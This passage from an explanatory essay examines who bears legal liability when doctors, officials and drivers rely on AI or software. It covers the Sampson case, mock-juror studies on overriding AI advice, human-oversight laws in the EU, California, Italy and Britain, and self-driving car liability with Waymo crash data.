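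The fraud claim shows another limit on the contract's effect. HeartWise's brochure said its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for heart disease, among other conditions. Josh's mother testified that she and Josh had probably looked at the company's website together before they booked. The court thought this was enough for a jury to consider whether Josh had relied on HeartWise's promises. It did not decide whether the promises were false or had caused his death, because the defendants had not raised either point before the trial judge.

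Lawyers should be careful about citing *Sampson* on the liability of doctors, because none of the justices ruled on whether relying on the software's report was careless. Mello and Guha write that the case went ahead on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software's answer or reached the right one themselves. The complaint did allege this, but the court revived the negligence claim for a procedural reason. The doctors had asked the trial judge to dismiss only the fraud claim, so the judge should not have dismissed the negligence claim as well. Two justices would have let that mistake stand because Alicia Sampson had not raised it with the trial judge.

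### Where *Sampson* fits

*Sampson* is one of the 51 decisions that Mello and Guha studied after reviewing 803 court cases. They found three main kinds of dispute over medical software. One kind involves software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, doctors thought they had scheduled a drug when they had not, and the patient's side blamed a confusing interface. Another involves software inside a device, such as an infusion pump that delivered a fatal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly.

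*Sampson* is one of the cases in which a doctor consulted software before deciding, and these are closest to the radiologist's position. The patient must show that the doctor was unreasonable to follow the software, or to depart from it. Mello and Guha point out that this is hard to prove when a program works well for some groups of patients and badly for others, because the doctor may have had no way of knowing that its answer was unreliable for this patient. Josh's case looks easier in that respect, if his cardiologist was right that a man of 29 should never have been in the programme.

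Mello and Guha also found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from older software. HeartWise's program compared measurements with set criteria, which is far simpler than what a neural network does when it reads images. A court could still apply a ruling about one to the other, even though a doctor can look up a set criterion but may be unable to find out why a neural network flagged a scan.

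Their review came out in February 2024, and the law has developed since. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. But Bettelheim reported in a later article that experts still see few established precedents on how AI changes a radiologist's own liability. The best evidence on that question comes from mock jurors.

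### Rating the doctor's decision

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, turned the ovarian cancer example into an experiment. In March 2020 they showed each participant one of four versions of the case. The AI recommended either the usual dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times as much, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The analysis covers 1,356 American adults. The researchers excluded another 704 people, nearly all for failing comprehension questions, but including them gave similar results.

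Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The average ratings were:

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
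| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In a 2020 study by Tobia and colleagues, people gave a doctor who chose the usual dose on an AI's advice a rating of 5.77, but gave one who chose it against the AI's advice only 4.55. The second doctor even scored a little lower than one who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people give credit both for accepted practice and for following the AI, and that malpractice law may therefore discourage the use of AI less than lawyers had feared.

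The repeat study supports part of this. Rejecting advice to give the usual dose lowered the rating in all three groups, though among Americans the drop shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The wording had changed somewhat between the studies, so the smaller drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, following and rejecting it now scored about the same. A doctor who overrode the AI to keep to accepted practice was therefore about as safe as one who followed it, though in principle she should be much safer.

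The German doctors' views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides whether the care was good enough. These doctors were more lenient than laypeople overall, but they were not especially lenient toward overrides, and they rated following the AI just as highly when it recommended the unusual dose. Their views are also relevant to England, where a judge almost always hears a negligence claim without a jury and depends on expert witnesses. The sample was small and came from four university hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues warn that its members may lack the specialist and courtroom experience of the experts courts usually appoint.

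Each story ends in harm, so the doctor has always either followed bad advice from the AI or rejected good advice. Cases that reach real courts are selected in the same way, because patients don't sue over overrides that worked. Of the radiologist's 60 overrides in the earlier example, only the 35 that failed could end up in court.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested a situation much closer to the radiologist's. They asked more than 1,300 people to decide imaginary lawsuits, according to the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

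When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the cancer case, according to Bettelheim. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein's team also included versions without AI, and kept the scan, the mistake and the injury the same in every version. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all.

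It isn't irrational to count the program's flag against the radiologist, since a competent radiologist would take it into account. The weight it deserves depends on how often the program raises false alarms, and fewer participants ruled against her when they were told the program's error rate.

Suppose a program checks 1,000 brain scans, of which 50 show a bleed. It flags 45 of those, along with 95 of the 950 clear ones. Only about a third of its 140 flags are correct, so a radiologist who examines a flagged scan and sees no bleed will often be right to dismiss the flag. A juror who knows only that the program was right this time is likely to think the radiologist ignored a near-certain warning.

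Radiologists who work with such programs tend to have the opposite impression. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about a program for finding brain bleeds. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and just two said they trusted the program when it conflicted with their first impression. Some of that distrust may be misplaced, as it was among the NHS arbitrators who overruled correct recalls. But jurors who presume that the AI is right would be judging people who have learned from daily use to presume otherwise.

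### One reading or two

The way a radiologist uses the program also affects how people judge her. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read one of two versions of the brain-bleed story in which the AI correctly flagged the bleed. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the flag, or read it first without the AI and then again with the flag on the screen. In both versions, she found no bleed and the patient suffered the same injury.

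When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist did two. The second figure is nearly the same as when the radiologist had no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), so the extra reading seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

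AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but this doesn't fit the story very well because the radiologist had rejected the machine's answer. Participants may have thought that looking twice showed more care, or they may have been impressed that she formed her own view before seeing the flag. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the version with two readings had both features. Nobody yet knows whether the second reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

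If the radiologist reads each scan first without the AI, the hospital also has a record of her first opinion, which it needs to judge her overrides. Bernstein's team expects this to reduce automation bias as well. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. The drawback is that radiologists would have to take an extra look at every scan, although the hospital bought the program to speed up reading.

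### From mock jurors to verdicts

These percentages do not measure a real radiologist's chance of losing a case. The participants read a short story and answered a question about the doctor's conduct. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, and Tobia and colleagues do not know whether jurors would tend to believe the expert who favours the AI. Real claimants also have to prove causation, which participants in the dosage experiments were either told to assume or given as part of the story. Most malpractice claims settle, though lawyers' expectations of a jury affect the settlement amount.

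The experiments are better evidence of what makes people blame a doctor than of how often they would. Participants in both countries judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting advice that matched accepted practice, and dismissing a correct flag led to harsher judgments for two different illnesses. But all the dosage results come from one story about one drug. Even the lowest rating in that research, 3.87 out of 7, was close to the midpoint, which means many participants thought a reasonable doctor might have overridden the AI.

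### Ordering a test to be safe

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, thinks AI will encourage it. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you", he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The extra test causes the patient discomfort and worry, and everyone shares the cost.

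The earlier figures for Hand's formula show why a radiologist might do this. Taking a biopsy from 100 patients whose flagged spots she reads as clear would cost £90,000 and prevent £50,000 of harm, so she may reasonably decline. But she does not pay for the biopsies. If she declines them all, one of the 100 patients will have a tumour and a record showing that it was flagged. If that patient sues, the jury will not hear from the 99 others who were spared a biopsy.

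*Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. A permanent record of the AI's findings can help a doctor who wrote down a good reason for disagreeing. It can also tempt developers to design the program with future lawsuits in mind, which Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, calls "algorithmic defensive design". Developers choose both what the program recommends and what goes into the record on which their liability will later depend. For instance, a program that flagged every faint shadow would leave evidence of a warning for almost any tumour a radiologist later missed.

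This pressure leads a radiologist to accept the program's flags and also keep her own, because few patients sue over an extra scan. If she instead accepted every answer the program gave, her results would match the program's, which in the worked example would be an improvement. If arbitrators in the British mammography study had been afraid to dismiss any recall by the AI or the first reader, they would have recalled about 3,860 more healthy women and about 117 more women with cancer. Some patients might think those recalls worthwhile. A test can be useful even if it finds nothing, and a doctor's fear of being sued will occasionally save a life. But that fear bears no relation to how patients would weigh a missed cancer against a needless recall.

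### Blame without control, and blame that is deserved

Madeleine Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputations of the system and its builders.

People seem to blame doctors. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Bettelheim, argue that because people see the operator as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They note that people consistently regard doctors as more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. Many radiologists expect to be held responsible. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent thought the radiologist would take legal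 responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

But a person who takes the blame is not always a crumple zone. The family's evidence in *Sampson* describes doctors who had plenty of control. They chose to offer the screening programme to a man of 29. They had his medical history forms, and he had come because of his father's death. The clinic held the ultrasound film, and in the four weeks between the tests and the follow-up appointment somebody could have looked at it, repeated the electrocardiogram or sent Josh to a cardiologist. The software's "normal" described a few measurements, and a doctor could have known that without understanding any code. The doctors may have good answers, which the appeal gave them no occasion to present. But if a jury accepted the family's account, it could fairly blame them for relying on the report.

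In advising hospitals on the risks of an AI tool, Mello and Guha consider, among other things, how likely people are to catch an error before it harms a patient. That depends partly on how much time people have and how much they can see of the tool's workings. The same facts help to decide who is to blame. A radiologist who could have taken a second look for £30, and who would probably have seen the tumour if she had, is responsible for not looking. If the hospital gives her only ten seconds for each flagged scan, or a program that displays only "recall" without marking the spot, the hospital bears much of the responsibility.

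Courts can divide the blame when both parties are at fault, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between a driver and Tesla. To do that, they need evidence about workload, staffing and the choice of program. The stories that the mock jurors read included none of this. A radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear how many scans she had to read that day and how often the program was wrong.

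## What do laws that require a human decision-maker change?

So far the radiologist has had the final say because her hospital gave it to her. In Italy a statute now gives it to her, and laws in the EU, California and Britain also require a person to take part in certain decisions. Most of these laws specify who must decide but not who pays if that person decides wrongly. Ordinary liability law determines that, and usually the professional or her employer pays. All of these laws require a person's involvement whether or not the person is more accurate than the machine.

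### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

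The rule is stricter for sensitive data, which include health records. A hospital that let a program clear lung scans without a radiologist would probably need each patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital could not meet this requirement by proving that the program missed fewer tumours than the radiologists.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the machine produces. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), limited one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it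 only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer a loan if the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

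A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose radiologists sign almost everything the program reports, but it would be harder to win. The hospital runs the program and employs the radiologists, so the patient can ask one organisation for an explanation. Frequent agreement is also weaker evidence that the radiologists are simply following the program. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the machine would agree on 720 even if neither saw the other's answer, whereas a bank that looks only at the score forms no opinion of its own.

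### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, school admissions and many medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

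- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

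Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, so an autonomous system can comply if somebody can watch and stop it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

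These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Systems used in listed areas such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market by its deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

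Both articles put their duties on organisations. They give the radiologist no new duty and no new protection from being sued, but they could help her if a patient does sue. If the hospital gives her ten seconds for each flagged scan, she can argue that it failed to provide the support Article 26 requires, and that failure is some evidence that the hospital was at fault.

### A named doctor for each refusal

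American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, a process called utilization review. *California SB 1120* (2024) prohibits insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

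California's legislators did not assume that doctors are more accurate than software. *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis written for them by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that AI has "a degree of accuracy and reliability that vastly exceeds human capabilities". It supports human oversight because the AI's data may be biased and its reasoning impossible to follow. The California Medical Association, whose members would keep the authority to make the decisions, sponsored the bill.

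The law also prohibits insurers from using a tool that bases its answer solely on data about a group. This partly conflicts with Paul Meehl's advice to trust a statistical table unless experts have a good record of spotting exceptions. Because the law says "solely", insurers can still use software that compares a patient with thousands of others, as long as it also takes her own records into account.

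An insurer that refuses a treatment must explain its clinical reasons and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) confirms that insurers must open their tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' performance, but it adds little to the statute.

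If an insurer breaks these rules, the state can fine it for each failure. The money goes into a state fund rather than to the patient, who must seek compensation under other laws. In those claims, insurers cannot use the protections that California gives doctors in malpractice cases, such as a limit on damages for pain and suffering, because the statute prevents them from counting as healthcare providers.

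### Italy's doctors and officials

Italy has the broadest rule. Law 132 of 2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lets AI support prevention, diagnosis and treatment but always leaves the decision to doctors. It also leaves judges every decision about the law, the facts and the evidence. FNOMCeO (2025), the national federation of Italian medical associations, explained the healthcare rule to doctors in almost the same words.

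The medical rule could prohibit some promising arrangements, such as automatically clearing low-risk scans, as in the Spanish breast-screening trial. An Italian hospital that wanted to copy this could argue that its doctors made the decision when they chose the cut-off for a low-risk scan. The word "always" makes that hard to argue, because no doctor would have decided anything about any individual woman.

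The rule on medical decisions does not mention liability, but the rule for public officials says that the person who uses AI to prepare an official decision remains solely responsible for it. The Italian word *responsabile* can mean either answerable for an act or liable to pay for it, so the effect on claims for damages is uncertain. But the wording ignores how much control the official really had, which makes it easy to turn her into a moral crumple zone.

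Elsewhere in the same law, Parliament gave the government twelve months to write further rules, including criteria for criminal liability that reflect how much control a person actually had over the AI. The government also has to make it easier for injured people to bring civil claims, for example by changing who has to prove what.

### Britain loosens the rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* summarises the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to encourage innovation.

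A British lender can now generally let a machine refuse a loan on its own. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Act changes much less for the hospital, because it keeps the prohibition on fully automated decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. To let a program clear scans alone, the hospital would still need the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest.

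Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about which cases meet that test, subject to Parliament's approval. The rule is easier on the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have intervened but never did would be enough to keep their decisions out of that category, but might not count as meaningful human involvement under the test for everyone else.

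The definition matters because meaningful involvement takes a decision outside these rules. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, points out that human review determines whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply, and can also be a separate duty. A council that has an officer look at every case may no longer have to give people the specific rights to comment on and contest an automated decision. People may not need those rights if the officer really thinks about each case, but if she only clicks "approve", they have lost the safeguards without getting a human decision.

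### Who pays under each rule

| Rule | What the person has to do | If the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and its British version | Take a real part in the decision, or intervene when someone asks | The organisation owes compensation only if it broke data protection law |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee the system and be able to override or stop it | Neither article provides compensation |
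| California's SB 1120 | Review the patient's case and decide what is medically necessary | The state may fine an insurer that broke the rules |
| Italy's rule for doctors | Make the medical decision | The rule does not mention liability |
| Italy's rule for officials | Make the official decision | The official is solely responsible |

Under most of these rules, an organisation can comply fully and still make a wrong decision. The injured person must then rely on general law, which usually requires proving that somebody was careless. A law that reserves a decision for a doctor weakens her defence that the machine in effect made it. It also stops her employer from removing her from the process, even when she no longer improves the results.

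Froomkin and colleagues wanted that last effect when they proposed making a doctor's meaningful review part of the standard of care. Italy's rule achieves part of it by statute. But the rule does not require doctors to use AI, and its text does not define how carefully they must consider the AI's answer before deciding.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that people usually cannot. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official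 when something goes wrong.

The bail study supports much of this, since most of the judges did worse than the risk score they were free to override. But Green's first claim is too strong if it means that oversight never works. A minority of the judges improved on the score, and the arbitrators in the British mammography study prevented many needless recalls, though they also missed some cancers.

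Whether the rules do more harm than good also depends on what agencies would do without them. If an agency would otherwise have rejected a bad algorithm, a rule that leads it to adopt the algorithm with a human checker makes people worse off. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a poor checker might catch a few errors. If the algorithm is better than the checker, however, the checker may do harm by replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

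Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. Public review suits a bail algorithm better than a hospital's choice between two scan readers, since few voters could judge the evidence on lung scans. A hospital could still follow the requirement for evidence by testing whether its radiologists' overrides of the AI help before making the radiologists responsible for every report.

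### How a rule produces a signature without a judgment

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 300 treatments a day, and the insurer employs two doctors to review them. Each doctor works eight hours and has 150 cases, which leaves just over three minutes per case. If reading a patient's records takes fifteen minutes, the two doctors can properly review 64 of the 300 cases, but they can still sign all of them.

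California's law forbids this in substance, since the doctor has to review and consider the patient's circumstances. But it sets a deadline for the insurer's decision, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and no minimum time for the doctor's review. An insurer therefore risks a fine for every late decision, while hasty reviews are much harder for the regulator to detect. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green observes that overseers face similar pressure from tight schedules and large numbers of cases.

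Employers may not realise that they have removed human judgment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports the ICO's main finding that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without realising it. They have therefore not provided the safeguards that the law requires.

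### Tests of meaningful review

The ICO (2026) consulted in March on draft guidance on telling a real review from a token one. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* lists the draft's main requirements. The reviewer must look at the decision while it can still be changed, have the power to change it, understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision.

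For the radiologist, this means seeing the scan as well as the program's answer before the report reaches the patient's doctor. She also needs to know how often the program is wrong. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. That would partly answer Berz's complaint that doctors cannot assess a program whose weaknesses are hidden.

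Authority can be weaker in practice than on paper. The hospital may let the radiologist override any of the program's answers, but require a written explanation only when she disagrees. Disagreeing then takes five minutes instead of a second, which gives a tired radiologist a reason to agree that is unrelated to the scan. Recording her own reading before seeing the program's answer would remove that reason.

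The AI Act requires logs, but none of the statutes in the table requires an organisation to count overrides or check how many were right. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if a tumour is discovered a year later.

The number of overrides can mislead. In the example with 60 overrides, the radiologist independently reached the same answer as the machine in 720 of 1,000 cases and overrode it in 60 of the other 280, or 21 per cent. Her signed answers therefore match the machine's in 940 cases, which looks like rubber-stamping if only the total is counted. A regulator who demanded more overrides would probably make her results worse, since 35 of the 60 were mistakes. A better check is to mix in some scans with known answers, including a few that the program gets wrong, and see whether she notices the errors.

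### What the person is there to do

A reviewer who never improves accuracy might still be useful for something else. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine jobs that a law might want a person to do, and one person may have several of them. The laws already described provide examples of most:

| Role | What the person is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, and adapting answers to individual cases | The Californian doctor who reviews a patient's circumstances |
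| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | The AI Act's stop button |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that people can accept | The clinical explanation for an insurer's refusal |
| Dignitary | Making sure people are not treated as mere data | The GDPR's right to human intervention |
| Accountability | Answering for the decision | The Italian official who is solely responsible |
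| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risk | A signature on a report |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | Two separate checks on a face match |
| Warm body | Keeping people in work | A rule that protects doctors' jobs |
| Interface | Helping people to deal with the system | An official who explains a benefits decision |

The different jobs a law might require a human decision-maker to do need different people and working conditions. A doctor who corrects the program's errors needs time and expertise, and the hospital can measure whether she succeeds. Someone who explains decisions to anxious people needs patience and a good understanding of each case, but need not be better than the program at finding tumours. If legislators don't decide which job they want done, nobody can tell whether the law is working, and employers can choose whichever job costs least.

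Crootof and colleagues warn against what they call the MABA-MABA approach, after an old engineering abbreviation for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators who follow it see that an algorithm is bad at something and add a person who is good at it, expecting to get the strengths of both. The combination can instead create new problems, as when people in the experiments overruled correct answers. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole arrangement, including the person's workload, training and equipment. Article 26 of the AI Act partly does this, whereas Italy's rule for doctors only specifies who decides.

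### What a named person can still do

Defenders of these laws can point to things a person does well even when the machine is more accurate. In California, a treating doctor can phone the reviewer who refused her patient's operation and ask why. She may have a test result the insurer never saw, and the reviewer has to listen to her as a fellow professional. She may not get a good answer, but the possibility of a call makes it harder for reviewers to sign 150 refusals a day that they cannot defend.

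Appeals can also improve accuracy, because the people affected help identify the machine's mistakes. Suppose a lender's program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right. 150 of the applicants it refused appeal, and the program was wrong about 80 of them. A reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time would decide 105 of the appeals correctly, compared with the program's 70. Correct decisions would rise from 900 to 935, even though the reviewer is less accurate than the program overall.

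A right of appeal works only if people have some idea that the decision was wrong. A borrower knows her own income and debts, so she may notice a mistake, but a patient whose scan the program wrongly cleared feels fine and has no reason to appeal. If 100 people appealed at random, the program would have been right about 90 of them and the same reviewer only about 70, so the appeals would make the results worse. A right of appeal is therefore a better substitute for routine human approval in lending than in cancer screening.

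A person can also stop a system that has begun to fail, but only if she notices the failure, and routine use did not expose the sepsis model's weakness. The person responsible for stopping the system needs regular figures on its errors and a manager who will accept the delays when she stops it.

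## What happens to liability when the machine decides?

A person who hands a decision over to a machine can usually stop being liable for it. Some of her liability passes to the company that built or runs the machine, or to an insurer, but rarely on the same terms, and an injured person may find that nobody has to pay. Britain has worked out this transfer of liability in most detail for self-driving cars.

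### The person in the driving seat

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer, is responsible for how the car drives. The person in a position to take the controls is called the user-in-charge. If a car needs no such person, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator oversees its journeys.

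Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives the user-in-charge immunity for the way the car drives while its self-driving feature is on. If the car jumps a red light, she commits no offence. Otherwise the law still treats her as the driver, so she needs a licence and has to stay sober. She can also be guilty of leaving the car illegally parked, not paying a toll, tampering with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to, or switching the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

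Handing control back to her fairly is harder. The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives her a set time to take over. When the time runs out, she loses her immunity, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. Suppose the car meets roadworks it cannot handle and gives her ten seconds, but she keeps reading a book. After that, the law treats her like any other driver who reads at the wheel.

The Act softens this in two ways. She stays immune if the car then breaches certain requirements of its authorisation. She also stays immune if she takes over and the car's earlier driving leads to an offence, as long as she then drives carefully and competently. For instance, if the car had already drifted across the road, she is not to blame for being on the wrong side when she grabs the wheel. But she has to prove that the feature was on and that her time had not run out, and she will probably need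 the car's records for that.

A driver who kills a pedestrian by dangerous driving can go to prison. If an authorised car drives the same way, nobody at the company faces a charge of dangerous driving for it. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation, and the Act makes it a crime to mislead the regulator about safety.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the car's insurer to compensate people hurt in an accident that the car caused while driving itself. The pedestrian does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

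Nobody in Britain has the new immunity yet. The 2024 Act became law that May, but the government didn't consult on the safety principles until June to September 2026, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final version. As of June 2026, a consultation on how to authorise cars was still to come. Maílis Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

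### How good does the car have to be?

Under the Act, the safety principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act confirm that ministers may aim higher, but the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes keeping that minimum rather than raising it. The standard is still higher than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk, tired or distracted.

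The department argues against a higher standard partly because nobody has defined one that a regulator could measure. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard, so the department says a stricter British rule would mean extra work for manufacturers. That work would delay the cars, and ordinary drivers would continue to cause deaths in the meantime.

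The department also decided against a numerical target, such as requiring collisions to be a fixed percentage below the rate for human drivers. Serious crashes are too rare for a small trial to measure. In the American cities described below, human drivers have roughly one serious-injury crash every five million miles, so a million miles without one is weak evidence that a car is safe. The draft principles therefore focus on behaviour, such as whether the car anticipates hazards and obeys the Highway Code.

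Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard unambitious, given what the machines can do. The American robotaxi company Waymo has published crash rates for 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
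|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. Its figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger car crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a federal estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower.

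The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The exact percentage is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would perform on a country lane in snow.

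Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, which makes their lead look larger than it would against a careful one. If careful and competent drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have about ten in every 100 million miles, compared with about one for Waymo. A manufacturer could then win authorisation for a car with ten times Waymo's rate.

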